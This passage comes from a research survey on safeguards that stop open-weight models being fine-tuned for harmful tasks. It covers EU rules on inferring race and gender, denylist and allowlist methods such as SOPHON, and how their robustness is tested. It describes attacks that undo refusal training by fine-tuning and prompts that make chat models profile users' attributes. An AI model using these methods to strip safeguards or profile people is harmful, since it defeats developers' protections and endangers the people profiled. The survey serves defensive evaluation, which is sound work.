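- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
- Nobody passes the data to other parties.
- The holder deletes the data once the bias is gone or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Records explain why the processing was necessary.

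*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists the change among those that weaken or complicate safeguards. The legislators argue that bias can also arise in systems that aren't high-risk and from how people use a system. One of their examples is a tool that scores applications for public permits and ends up shutting some groups out of public services. Both sides have a point, since a dataset that shows who belongs to which minority is useful for finding discrimination but dangerous if it leaks. But gender isn't a special category, so an auditor who infers only gender doesn't need Article 4a.

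None of the six conditions restricts what a classifier computes. They concern why somebody needs the data, who can see them and when they disappear. A safeguard in a model's weights has no way to check any of this. It can act only on the task, so it can follow some of the legal criteria and not others:

| Legal criterion | How EU law uses it | What a safeguard in the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
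| Attribute | The ban covers race and religion but not gender | Block the matching labels in $D_H$ |
| Data source | The ban covers faces and voices but not the content of a text | Block one type of input, without knowing whether the user obtained it lawfully |
| Purpose | Article 4a allows processing needed to detect and correct bias | Nothing |
| Individual or group result | The ban requires individual categorisation | Nothing, if the user adds up individual outputs afterwards |

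A defender could follow the first two rows and train a model to resist learning race from faces. The safeguard would then match the ban more closely, but it would also block the exempt labelling of a hiring dataset, because a developer balancing that dataset and an advertiser targeting people by race can train on the same faces with the same labels.

### Substitution

Blocking the right label may still not prevent the harmful use, because a state can target a correlated feature instead, as Henderson and colleagues concede. If a safeguard makes it hard to train a model to recognise the religion of a text's author, the state could train it to recognise mentions of a particular festival, or the dialect of a region where most people belong to the religious minority it is targeting. These tasks have different labels, and the objective in the blocking experiment penalises success only on the labels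 in $D_H$.

The safeguard might also hinder some of these substitutes if the model relies on the same internal features for them, but the experiment didn't test this. Any such effect would hinder a linguist who studies the dialect as much as it hinders the state. Adding every correlated feature to $D_H$ has the same drawback, and there is no clear point at which to stop adding them.

The experiment's benign task, recognising professions, could itself substitute for inferring gender, because some professions employ mostly women and others mostly men. The safeguarded model remains good at this task, so someone looking for women could use it to pick out nurses. They would find many women, but would miss those in other jobs and include some men.

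A state may not need a language model to infer race, because it can use names, addresses and census data. A safeguard against inferring race from text does not prevent this. In the CFPB's mortgage data, the estimated probability that an applicant was Black had a correlation with reported race of 0.58 when based on address alone, 0.40 when based on surname alone, and 0.70 when based on both.

Blocking the label might make the harmful use harder, because substitutes are usually less accurate, but the loss of accuracy could ruin an audit and still leave persecution workable. The errors in BISG were enough to hide a large part of the disparity in small-business lending. A government rounding up members of a minority can tolerate many errors, because the people it wrongly puts on the list suffer the consequences.

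Lawmakers also have to deal with substitutes for protected attributes. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system that claims to deduce people's race from their voice is illegal, but one that sorts them by skin or eye colour is not, even though skin colour is an obvious substitute for race. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that whether the ban applies depends largely on a system's objective and design. A regulator who suspects that "skin colour" is a cover for race can ask the company for its documents and look at how it uses the output, which a safeguard cannot do.

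### Inference by prompting alone

The blocking experiment assumed that an attacker has to fine-tune the model. That was reasonable for BERT-tiny, which can't answer questions and needs at least a new final layer to produce a gender label. But an attacker can ask a modern chat model for the label without fine-tuning it.

Recent research treats this as the standard form of the attack. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines it for a frozen model, whose parameters the attacker never changes. The attacker has texts by multiple users and wants to know attributes such as each user's age, location and gender. They put each text between the same instructions and send the result to the model, which returns a guess for each attribute. Success is measured by accuracy over all users and attributes, which the attacker can improve by rewording the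 instructions.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) uses a similar set-up, and its example prompt describes the model as an expert investigator with years of experience in online profiling. The prompt may contain nothing about the user except their text, so any correct answer has to come from clues in the writing. In one example, the user lives in Qatar and the model guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain. Such a list narrows the search considerably even when the first guess is wrong.

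Researchers were predicting authors' attributes from text long before chat models. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how people try to protect themselves, notes that language models have made these predictions more accurate and easier to carry out at scale, and can also make them from images. The technique also has legitimate users. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez note that researchers now use language models to estimate race without training them for the task.

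This leaves a safeguard against fine-tuning with much less to protect, because an attacker has no reason to fine-tune a model that already answers correctly when asked. Prompting also undermines the assumption that labelled data are scarce. The attackers in the blocking experiment had at most 200 labelled biographies, but an attacker with access to any capable chat model can have it label as many as they like, then use them to train a small classifier from scratch. Some of the labels will be wrong.

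To hinder this use, a defender would first have to stop the released model from making the inference, then make the ability hard to restore through fine-tuning. One option is to train the model to refuse such requests, but it would then refuse auditors too. The other is unlearning, which means training the model to lose the ability. But inferring gender is part of understanding ordinary text. A model that translates "my doctor" into Spanish has to choose between *médico* and *médica*, and the only clue may be a "she" two sentences earlier. It is hard to see how a model could lose the ability to infer strangers' gender but keep it for translation.

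Some protective measures change the text instead of the model. *Beyond PII* describes browser extensions that highlight personal information in a message so that the user can remove or blur it before sending. These extensions help against any model, even one without a safeguard, but only if the user knows what to remove. For example, someone who deletes the name of their home town can still reveal it by mentioning the local tram.

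## Listing forbidden tasks or listing permitted ones

The safeguards described so far use a denylist, in which the defender names a task to block, such as identifying gender from a biography, and the safeguard is meant to leave other tasks alone. With an allowlist, the defender names the permitted tasks, and the safeguard is meant to block all others.

The main difference is that a denylist permits tasks nobody thought of, while an allowlist blocks them. Computer security generally favours allowlists, partly because their mistakes are easier to notice. A legitimate user who is locked out will complain, but an intruder who gets in will keep quiet. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because someone whose benign fine-tuning fails may well blame their own data rather than the safeguard.

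### Non-transferable learning

*Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method for image classifiers, with one version that lists forbidden tasks and another that lists permitted ones. The method was meant to let model owners control which data their models work on. The paper gives the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to prevent teenagers from using it.

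Their main tests used five collections of digit images, including handwritten digits (MNIST), the same kind of digits on varied backgrounds (MNIST-M) and computer-generated digits (SYN-D). The classifier always has to name the digit, so the paper's lists specify kinds of image, which it calls domains.

In the denylist version, "target-specified" learning, the defender has labelled images from the forbidden domain. These form $D_H$, and the permitted images form $D_B$. Training minimises

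$$L_B - \min\big(\beta,\ \alpha\, L_H\, d\big), \qquad d = \min\big(\beta',\ \alpha'\,\mathrm{MMD}\big),$$

where $L_B$ and $L_H$ are the losses on the two datasets. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how differently the network represents the two kinds of image internally. The objective therefore rewards a low loss on permitted images, a high loss on forbidden ones, and a large distance between their representations. Without the distance term, the network could meet the objective by changing little more than its final layers, which a user could retrain with a few labelled images. The caps $\beta$ and $\beta'$ stop the forbidden images from dominating the training.

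The allowlist version, "source-only" learning, starts with only the permitted images. The objective still requires a $D_H$, so the defender makes one. The defender first trains a generative adversarial network on the permitted images, so that one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from them. The defender then trains the generator further, so that its images still show a recognisable digit but lie at a set distance from the real ones. Wang and colleagues used five distances. At each distance, they made four sets of images by freezing different parts of the generator, so that the artificial images would not all differ from the real ones in the same way. Training then proceeds as in the denylist version.

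The table gives the accuracy for two choices of permitted images. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Permitted images | Tested on | Ordinary training | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M | MNIST-M | 91.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| MNIST-M | MNIST | 97.0% | 11.7% | 14.7% |
| SYN-D | SYN-D | 97.2% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| SYN-D | MNIST | 60.4% | 10.7% | 39.2% |

With MNIST-M as the permitted domain, the allowlist did almost as well as the denylist, although the defender had no examples of the forbidden domain. With SYN-D as the permitted domain, the model was still almost four times as accurate on MNIST as guessing. The generator produces images similar to the permitted ones, and MNIST may lie outside the range it covered. With an allowlist, the defender doesn't have to list harms, but still needs a sample of "everything else", and the safeguard can fail where that sample is sparse.

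### SOPHON

Neither version of non-transferable learning included fine-tuning on the forbidden domain in its objective. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on that domain after protecting it with the denylist version. When they updated all of its weights, it reached 84% to 87% accuracy there, about the same as an unprotected model.

SOPHON is a denylist designed to survive fine-tuning. The defender chooses a "restricted domain" on the basis of widely recognised unethical uses and collects samples from it as $D_H$. The original task supplies $D_B$. If $\phi$ is a fine-tuning procedure from a set $\Phi$ that an attacker might use, and $f_\theta$ is the released model, SOPHON minimises

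$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_H,\ \phi\sim\Phi}\ \ell\big(\phi(f_\theta)(x)\big) + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_B}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x)\big),$$

with $\mu$ setting the balance between blocking the restricted domain and keeping the original task.

SOPHON alternates between two training phases. The suppression phase works much like MLAC, the method in the gender experiment, and simulates a 50-step attack on $D_H$. But SOPHON picks the simulated attacker's learning rate and batch size at random from a wide range, and uses an approximation that avoids differentiating through the whole attack. In the reinforcement phase, the defender trains the model on $D_B$ as usual.

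Rewarding a high loss on $D_H$ made training unstable, because the gradient of the usual loss grows with the errors. Deng and colleagues therefore designed two other losses to use with classifiers. The inverse cross-entropy loss, $-\ln(1-q)$, pushes the probability $q$ of the correct label towards zero. The uniform loss pushes the model to give every label the same probability.

The choice of loss also determines how broad the denylist is, even when the images in $D_H$ stay the same. Inverse cross-entropy needs labels, so it targets one labelled task. If the images are faces labelled by race, this loss suppresses race classification and can leave gender classification intact. The uniform loss uses only the images, so it suppresses every classification task on faces, including harmless ones such as checking whether anyone in a group photo has their eyes closed.

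In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained a network on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easy-to-classify categories. The restricted domain was CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, which stood in for something harmful. After 20 passes through the attacker's data, the protected model reached 10.4% to 15.2% accuracy, depending on which layers the attacker retrained. A network trained from scratch reached 62.7%. Accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%.

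These results depended on the training method. With two other common optimisers and 50 passes, the protected model reached 76% and 79%, which was better than training from scratch but took about ten times as many passes. The defender and the attacker each used half of the same dataset, so the experiment didn't test whether the protection covers a different collection of animals and vehicles.

A denylist is supposed to leave every task outside the restricted domain open, but SOPHON's objective, like MLAC's, protects only the original task.

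Later tests were less favourable to both methods. In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) compared five methods on nine groups of datasets. On DomainNet, one of the more complex groups, non-transferable learning cut accuracy on the permitted images from 45.6% to 7.6%. On Office-Home, it preserved accuracy on the permitted images but lowered accuracy on the forbidden ones only from 36.9% to 32.4%. The type of error therefore differed between the two groups, even though the method and the form of the list were the same.

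In a test on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two similar image collections, SOPHON's accuracy on permitted images was 69.5%, against 88.2% for ordinary training. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forbidden training images then raised its accuracy on forbidden images from 24.8% to 72.9%. The choice of domains may explain some of the difference from the original results. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have the same classes in this test, so the model has to recognise a horse in one collection and fail to recognise it in the other. The original results used ImageNette and CIFAR-10, which have much less in common.

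Other researchers moved on to larger generative models. *Patronus* (2025), which protects text-to-image models, says earlier non-fine-tunable learning focused on simple classification tasks and is hard to apply to models with several components and extensive pretraining. SOPHON did block a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, from learning to produce faces, but that model had been pretrained only on the small pictures of CIFAR-100. Hong and colleagues argue that the existing methods could also defend language models, with safety training data as the permitted domain and harmful data as the forbidden one.

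### Four denylists for language models

Most safeguards for language models use a denylist. Zloczower and colleagues sort 15 of these safeguards into four loss templates. All four include an alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, which rewards refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones well. The templates differ in how they represent the attacker, and so in what they require from $D_H$ and $D_B$.

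**Robust alignment.** The defender looks for weights at which the model still behaves well after a small disturbance $\delta$ to its weights or internal activations:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the defender allows for, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on benign tasks. In its simplest form, this template needs only harmful prompts with refusals from $D_H$, so nobody has to collect harmful answers. $D_B$ supplies benign prompts with good answers. The template relies on refusals learned from the listed prompts carrying over to unlisted harms, and on benign tasks outside $D_B$ remaining learnable even though the weights now resist some changes. A tester can find mistakes in the list before release by prompting the model, which may answer a type of harmful request the defender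 left out and will refuse a benign request that got into $D_H$ by accident.

**Information removal.** The second template tries to remove what the model could use to produce harmful text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \alpha\,R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_H).$$

$\mathcal{L}_h$ is the loss on harmful answers, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the model's activations on harmful text. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) does this by pushing those activations towards random noise. Its $D_H$ has to contain harmful answers as well as prompts, and its $D_B$ has to represent the abilities worth keeping. If a task is in neither dataset and the model represents it similarly to the harmful text, the model may lose information the task needs. If somebody mislabelled ordinary pharmacology as harmful, the model would get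 worse at it and would be hard to retrain on it. A harm omitted from $D_H$ would remain easy to learn.

Rosati and colleagues report that their protection extends to kinds of harm left out of training, provided that these come from the same distribution as the attacker's data. They also tried to cover malicious code, but their method requires a model that refuses harmful requests, and the models they started from already wrote malicious code when asked. In practice, their denylist could therefore include only harms that an earlier developer had already trained the model to refuse.

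**Look-ahead.** MLAC belongs to the third template, which simulates an attack and places a condition on the resulting model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_H).$$

$R$ can penalise success at the harmful task. It can also reward the attacked model for becoming useless, but the defender then needs benign data to measure how much ability the model has lost. $D_H$ has to be realistic enough to train the simulated attacker. The template assumes that harmful tasks outside $D_H$ resemble the simulated attack and that benign tasks outside $D_B$ don't. If this assumption is wrong, the released model can still look normal. The defender may discover that $D_H$ wrongly includes a benign task only when a benign user tries to fine-tune the model, and that it leaves out a harmful one only when an attacker succeeds.

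**Coupling.** The fourth template ties progress on harmful data to damage elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_H, D_B).$$

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) trains a model so that the gradient $g_H$ of its loss on harmful data opposes the gradient $g_B$ of its loss on benign data. A fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on harmful data changes the benign loss by about $-\eta\, g_B\cdot g_H$. This change is positive when the gradients oppose each other, so the attacker damages the model's general abilities. The harmful data $D_H$ consists of 4,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, and the benign data $D_B$ consists of 4,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

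In the coupling template, $D_B$ determines which abilities an attacker will lose. An ability missing from it, such as fluency in some language, might survive the attack. The template also assumes that no benign user's data move the weights in the same direction as $D_H$. But a charity might want a model to play an abusive caller so that it can train helpline volunteers. Its examples may look much like BeaverTails, and fine-tuning on them could make the model collapse. That error would be easy to notice, whereas a harmful task missing from the list would cause no collapse.

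The six safeguards whose resistance eroded in Zloczower and colleagues' longer attacks include at least one from every template except information removal.

### From examples to a domain

In all four templates, the examples in $D_H$ have to represent a whole domain of harm. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far a safeguard built from such examples generalizes beyond them. Their safeguard first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on $D_H$ to find the internal units that become more active. It then trains the real model to keep those units in a range where their output barely changes with their input, so that later fine-tuning on similar data gets only a weak training signal through them.

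In one experiment, the forbidden domain was facts about 20 fictitious authors that the model had never seen. The defender had ten questions and answers about each author, and the attacker had either the same ten or ten different ones about the same authors. The researchers measured extraction strength, which is roughly how much of a correct answer the model can complete on its own.

When Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, was attacked without the safeguard, extraction strength was 90.9% at the fifth checkpoint. The safeguard cut this to 45.1% when the defender and attacker had the same facts. When they had different facts, extraction strength was 92.9%, so the safeguard gave no protection at that point. The defender had listed the right authors but had in effect blocked only particular sentences about them.

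This is a hard case for any denylist, because knowing an author's birthplace doesn't help much in predicting which prizes they won. Knowledge may be easier to cover when its facts are more closely related. On questions about hazardous biology, the safeguard held accuracy after an attack to 34.1%, compared with 65.4% for the unprotected model, even though the defender and the attacker used different documents. But the model in that test already had the knowledge, and the safeguard also had to remove it, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

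With the safeguard, three smaller models could still learn from material on an unrelated subject, economics, and their final loss was within 0.005 of the unprotected models'. The MLAC experiment lacked this kind of evidence, though the evidence here covers only one subject.

### Allowlists for general-purpose models

The easiest allowlist to write for a language model lists the kinds of requests it may answer. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) trains a model to answer queries from a set of "accept" tasks and refuse those from a set of "reject" tasks, without getting worse at the accepted ones. A bank could use this to keep its assistant on banking. The method still needs examples of what to reject, much as source-only learning needs artificial images. Its objective also covers only what the model answers, not what someone could later train it to do.

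Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, try to restrict fine-tuning in general instead of listing forbidden tasks. They object that a denylist requires the data or task objectives it is meant to restrict, and that developers can't foresee how people will adapt a released model. Their alternative, private mask pre-training, updates only 70% of a model's weights during pretraining and leaves the rest at their random starting values. The developer releases all the weights but keeps the mask, a record of which ones were trained, secret. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the untrained weights, which tends to make it less effective. Anyone who has the mask can update only the trained weights and usually gets better results.

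This method needs no $D_H$, and it affects benign and harmful fine-tuning alike. In tests on ordinary language tasks, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that was fully fine-tuned without the mask reached 76.0% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive, compared with 83.1% for a model pretrained normally. At judging whether a sentence answers a question, it reached 63.8% instead of 79.4%. Both models had started at about 50% on both tasks. Fine-tuning without the mask was therefore less effective for benign users, but it still raised accuracy by 13 to 25 points. If harmful tasks behave similarly, an attacker would also keep much of the benefit of fine-tuning.

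Private mask pre-training works as an allowlist of people, since anyone who has the mask can adapt the model to any task, including a harmful one. Non-transferable learning has a similar variant, in which a classifier works only on images that carry a faint pattern chosen by the owner. With MNIST as the permitted set, it recognised 98.5% of the marked digits and averaged 13.0% accuracy on everything else, including unmarked MNIST. In both cases the developer has to decide whom to trust instead of defining harmful tasks, and can't control what those people do or whether they share the mask or pattern.

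An allowlist of tasks makes most sense for a model with a narrow purpose. The developer of a chest X-ray classifier can list its uses, and few people lose anything if it is useless for other images. But people value general-purpose open-weight models largely because they can cheaply adapt them to needs the developer never considered. An allowlist removes most of that value, and it is more likely to leave out the needs of a small clinic or a speaker of a minority language than those of a large company.

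For these models, a denylist is the more practical choice, provided that the safeguard leaves unlisted tasks trainable. However, a denylist misses any harm that nobody anticipated, such as the fine-tuning of GPT-J on 4chan posts.

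## How selectivity is tested

A denylist should block the tasks on it and leave others trainable, so a test has to measure both. Researchers who test safeguards on language models often use the checklist in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024), which lists four conditions a model must meet to count as "immunized".

### The four immunization conditions

Let $M_t$ be the ordinary model after $t$ steps of fine-tuning and $M^*_t$ the safeguarded model after the same number of steps, so $M_0$ and $M^*_0$ are the two models at release. The function $f$ measures how harmful a model's output is, and $g$ measures how well the model does on harmless material.

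The first condition is resistance. The defender picks a threshold $\varphi$, the highest harmfulness they will accept. Under strong resistance, the model never crosses it, however long the attacker trains on $D_H$:

$$f(M^*_t, D_H) \le \varphi \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Under weak resistance, the model may cross the threshold eventually, and the defender tries to make the first crossing,

$$t_{\text{cross}} = \min\{\,t : f(M^*_t, D_H) > \varphi\,\},$$

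come so late that the attacker runs out of money or time.

Stability means that the released model is about as useful as it would have been without the safeguard. On some benign reference data,

$$g(M^*_0, D_B^{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_0, D_B^{\text{ref}}).$$

To test generalization, the tester splits $D_H$ into two parts with no examples in common, gives the defender one part to build the safeguard, and attacks with the other. The resistance condition should still hold, even though the defender has never seen the attacker's examples. A test of in-domain generalization uses two parts of the same kind, such as two sets of toxic text. A test of cross-domain generalization is harder and uses parts of different kinds. For example, the defender might train against toxic text while the attacker uses harmful questions and answers.

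Trainability means that harmless fine-tuning still works, at about the usual cost:

$$g(M^*_{t_1}, D_B^{\text{new}}) \approx g(M_{t_2}, D_B^{\text{new}}), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $D_B^{\text{new}}$ is a harmless task that the model has not yet learned, and $\epsilon$ is the number of extra training steps the defender will tolerate.

Trainability is the only optional one of the four conditions, because a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers include it because fine-tuning is useful to companies and scientists, and because of the pressure to undo safeguards described earlier. They found some evidence of that pressure in February 2024, when a search for "uncensored" on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, returned 267 results. Such models answer requests that ordinary ones refuse, which suits fiction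 and role-play but can also produce illegal content. The search turned up no models explicitly trained for fraud or other crimes. A selective safeguard does need trainability, though, because a model that nobody can fine-tune could meet the other three conditions perfectly.

### Choosing a measure of harm

The formulas look precise, but $f$, $g$, $\varphi$ and the datasets are all left for the tester to fill in.

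The researchers' demonstration shows how much the result depends on $f$. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to have a high loss on harmful answers from BeaverTails, then attacked it with the same kind of data. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The original model had averaged 1.22, which became the threshold. After 75 steps of the attack, the safeguarded model also scored 1.22, which met the threshold, but GPT-4 was rating broken text as harmless. The model's answer to a question about clogging a toilet began "a the the whole of your own". The model also failed the trainability test. The researchers presented this as an illustration of the method and warned that nobody had properly validated the rating scale.

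Another common measure is a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) counts an answer as harmful when this probability is above 0.6. The classifier can err in the opposite direction from the GPT-4 rating, because it can flag repetitive or disfluent text as harmful. A safeguard that makes the attacked model produce nonsense could therefore succeed by the GPT-4 rating and fail by the classifier.

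Even on fluent text, measures of harm agree only moderately. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models and scored them with StrongREJECT, which rates how far an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. Increases in this score correlated at 0.54 to 0.71 with increases in three other harm scores. They also counted an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful had dropped from 59% to 18% on that test, and it is doubtful how much practical help such a model could give a criminal.

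### Moving the threshold

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* offers two ways to set the harmfulness threshold $\varphi$. The strict threshold is the ordinary model's harmfulness before any attack. The lenient one only requires the safeguarded model to be less harmful than the ordinary model after both undergo the same attack. The researchers don't consider the lenient version a real defence, but think it is a useful first goal on difficult datasets.

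Recent results show how far apart these thresholds are. Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON, a safeguard that aims to flatten the harmful loss around the released weights and raise its condition number. They simulated a fine-tuning service in which a customer uploads 1,000 examples, mostly school arithmetic, with a varying share of harmful ones mixed in. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to 699 malicious questions that a classifier flags afterwards. For Llama-2-7B, the scores were:

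| Harmful share of the upload | Ordinary safety training | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05% | 1.86% |
| 5% | 10.68% | 2.00% |
| 10% | 15.59% | 2.20% |
| 15% | 19.06% | 3.62% |
| 20% | 23.94% | 3.72% |
| 25% | 27.85% | 7.06% |

The strict threshold is 0.81%, which is what the model with ordinary safety training scored before any fine-tuning. BECON fails it in every row, even the first, where the customer uploaded only arithmetic. It meets the lenient threshold in every row. With a fixed threshold of 5%, it succeeds up to a harmful share of 20% and fails at 25%.

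All three verdicts come from the same column of numbers. The strict threshold seems too strict here, since it counts a customer who uploads arithmetic problems as a successful attacker. But a threshold of 5% would allow about 35 harmful answers out of 699, and the experiment doesn't show whether that is tolerable. That presumably depends on what the answers are about, but the harmful score counts each flagged answer once, so 35 insults would raise it more than one working recipe for a nerve agent, even though they do less damage.

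### Choosing what should stay the same

Stability and trainability depend in the same way on which benign data the tester picks. Nguyen and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with and without BECON when there was no attack. The first four rows of the table give the released model's results on general knowledge, truthfulness, school science and everyday reasoning. The last three give its accuracy after harmless fine-tuning on each task.

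| Test | Without BECON | With BECON |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.66% | 45.14% |
| TruthfulQA | 38.94% | 42.54% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.30% | 71.74% |
| HellaSwag | 58.96% | 55.26% |
| SST2, after fine-tuning | 93.90% | 93.50% |
| AGNEWS, after fine-tuning | 84.10% | 88.47% |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning | 18.17% | 15.97% |

BECON appears stable when MMLU is the only reference data, but testing on ARC-Easy shows a loss of 4.6 points. The trainability results are also mixed. The model learned to sort news better than before, but lost about an eighth of its accuracy in arithmetic, where it was already weak.

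The arithmetic result also depends on which model BECON is compared with. In the simulated service, the model with ordinary safety training scored 12.23% on arithmetic when the upload contained no harmful examples. BECON scored 15.97%, as in the table, which is 3.7 points above that model and 2.2 points below the original model. The first comparison is probably more relevant to a developer who was going to do safety training anyway, while a user choosing between BECON and an unprotected model would care about the second.

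A score can also fall for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR, the safeguard proposed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cut a model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. The model lost about 8 of those points because it didn't give its answers in the requested format.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing trainability on tasks that the model does badly before training, since otherwise there is little learning to observe. Rosati and colleagues followed this advice when they tested representation noising, their information-removal safeguard. In one of their tasks, ViGGO, the model turns sentences about video games into structured records. Its score, which measures word overlap with the correct record, rose from about 0.2 to 0.83 both with and without the safeguard. On four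 similar tasks, the scores with and without the safeguard were almost as close.

The researchers also attacked the model after the harmless fine-tuning, which none of the four conditions requires. The protection held after training on four of the five tasks, with harmfulness at 0.08 or below on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on the fifth, CACAPO, the attack raised harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the same attack on the model as released. Ordinary users may therefore weaken a safeguard unintentionally, and a test that only attacks the released model will miss this.

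### The usual benign tasks

Much of the research on fine-tuning services uses the same few datasets. The harmful examples come from BeaverTails, which contains more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm. One of its questions asks how to steal from a cash register at work. The benign tasks are usually these:

- SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews, which the model has to label positive or negative.
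- AGNEWS consists of news articles, which it has to sort into world, sports, business, and science and technology.
- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps.

BECON, *Antibody* and the method in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) were all tested on these three. Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier studies reused some BeaverTails examples across the data for building the safeguard, attacking it and scoring the result. To avoid this overlap, they made three separate sets.

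The larger problem is that the benign tasks have little in common with the harmful ones, so a safeguard could tell them apart without any concept of harm. Classifying a film review differs from giving advice on stealing in subject, in the wording of the instruction and in the form of the answer, which is a single word for the review and a paragraph for the advice. A safeguard that blocked all training on long answers to personal questions could do very well on SST2 and AGNEWS, but it would be useless to anyone building a medical or legal assistant.

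The benign half of the test also appears to be easy. On SST2 with Llama-2-7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary training and four safeguards. Harmful scores ranged from 11% to 44%, but accuracies were all between 91.7% and 93.2%. A benign task on which every method gets nearly the same result can't show which method is more selective.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. *GradShield* (2026) scores each training example by how much harm fine-tuning on it would do. Three harmful datasets generally scored higher than two ordinary benign ones, a set of dialogue summaries and the general instructions in Alpaca. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which describes the coupling safeguard that makes harmful training damage the model, replaced Alpaca with mathematics problems as the benign dataset $D_B$ and found that the choice was not critical. The defender therefore doesn't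 have to search for the perfect $D_B$. But if general instructions and mathematics are interchangeable, both are probably far from the harmful data, and neither shows what happens with benign data close to it.

In this respect the current test is easier than the first experiment on task blocking, in which the harmful and benign tasks at least used the same biographies.

### Blocking every harmful example

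A measurement from August 2026 gives some idea of the cost when the two kinds of data are harder to separate. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, add a fixed component after the last of the model's main layers. It multiplies the model's internal representation $h$ of a training example by a matrix $W$, which the defender has chosen so that the product is close to zero for harmful examples. The component then computes

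$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

and stops the training signal if $r(h)$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, so the layers before it learn nothing from that example. The method assumes that attackers cannot cheaply remove the component, which is a lot to assume of a model whose other weights are open.

In the main experiment, the defender set $\tau$ to the highest ratio found among the harmful reference examples, so the component blocked all of them. The safe pass rate is the share of safe examples that still get through:

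| Source of the harmful examples | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100% | 100% |
| HarmfulBench | 100% | 100% |
| BeaverTails | 79% | 69% |

With the component in place, harmful fine-tuning had no effect on how often the models complied with harmful requests. Llama's compliance rate on BeaverTails stayed at 3.5%, whereas without a safeguard it rose to 78%. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the attackers used examples that the defender's reference set already covered. The safe pass rates are more informative. To block every harmful BeaverTails example, the defender also had to stop Llama from learning from 31% of the safe ones.

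The threshold explains part of this. For Qwen, the hardest harmful example to block in BeaverTails required a $\tau$ more than seven times higher than the hardest in JailbreakBench, and a higher $\tau$ also blocks more safe examples. In a separate experiment, the researchers set $\tau$ to block 95% of the harmful BeaverTails examples. Between 98% and 100% of Alpaca examples then got through for Qwen, and more than 75% for Llama. Much of the blocking of safe examples may therefore come from setting $\tau$ high enough to catch the last few harmful ones. The choice of safe data probably matters too, since Huang and colleagues say that safe examples from BeaverTails are harder to separate from harmful ones than those from Alpaca.

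The safe pass rate counts examples, so it doesn't measure the quality of a benign user's fine-tuned model. Losing 31% of a varied dataset at random might do little damage. But if the blocked examples are concentrated in one subject, such as questions about drugs, someone building an assistant for a pharmacy could lose nearly all the examples they need.

The rates can also change after release, because further training alters $h$ while $\tau$ stays fixed. The researchers trained the protected Qwen model on benign data unlike the data they had used to set the threshold. At a moderate learning rate, the safe pass rate fell from 79% to 59%, and the component still blocked all the harmful examples. At a high learning rate, the component no longer blocked anything, so the safe pass rate rose to 100%, which would look like the best result if a tester reported only that rate.

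### Harms left out of the harmful dataset

Rosati and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on generalization. They withheld one BeaverTails category at a time from the defender, such as crime or violence, and then attacked with 1,000 examples from it. Across five categories and three learning rates, harmfulness after the attack was between 0.00 and 0.14 with representation noising, and between 0.40 and 0.81 without it.

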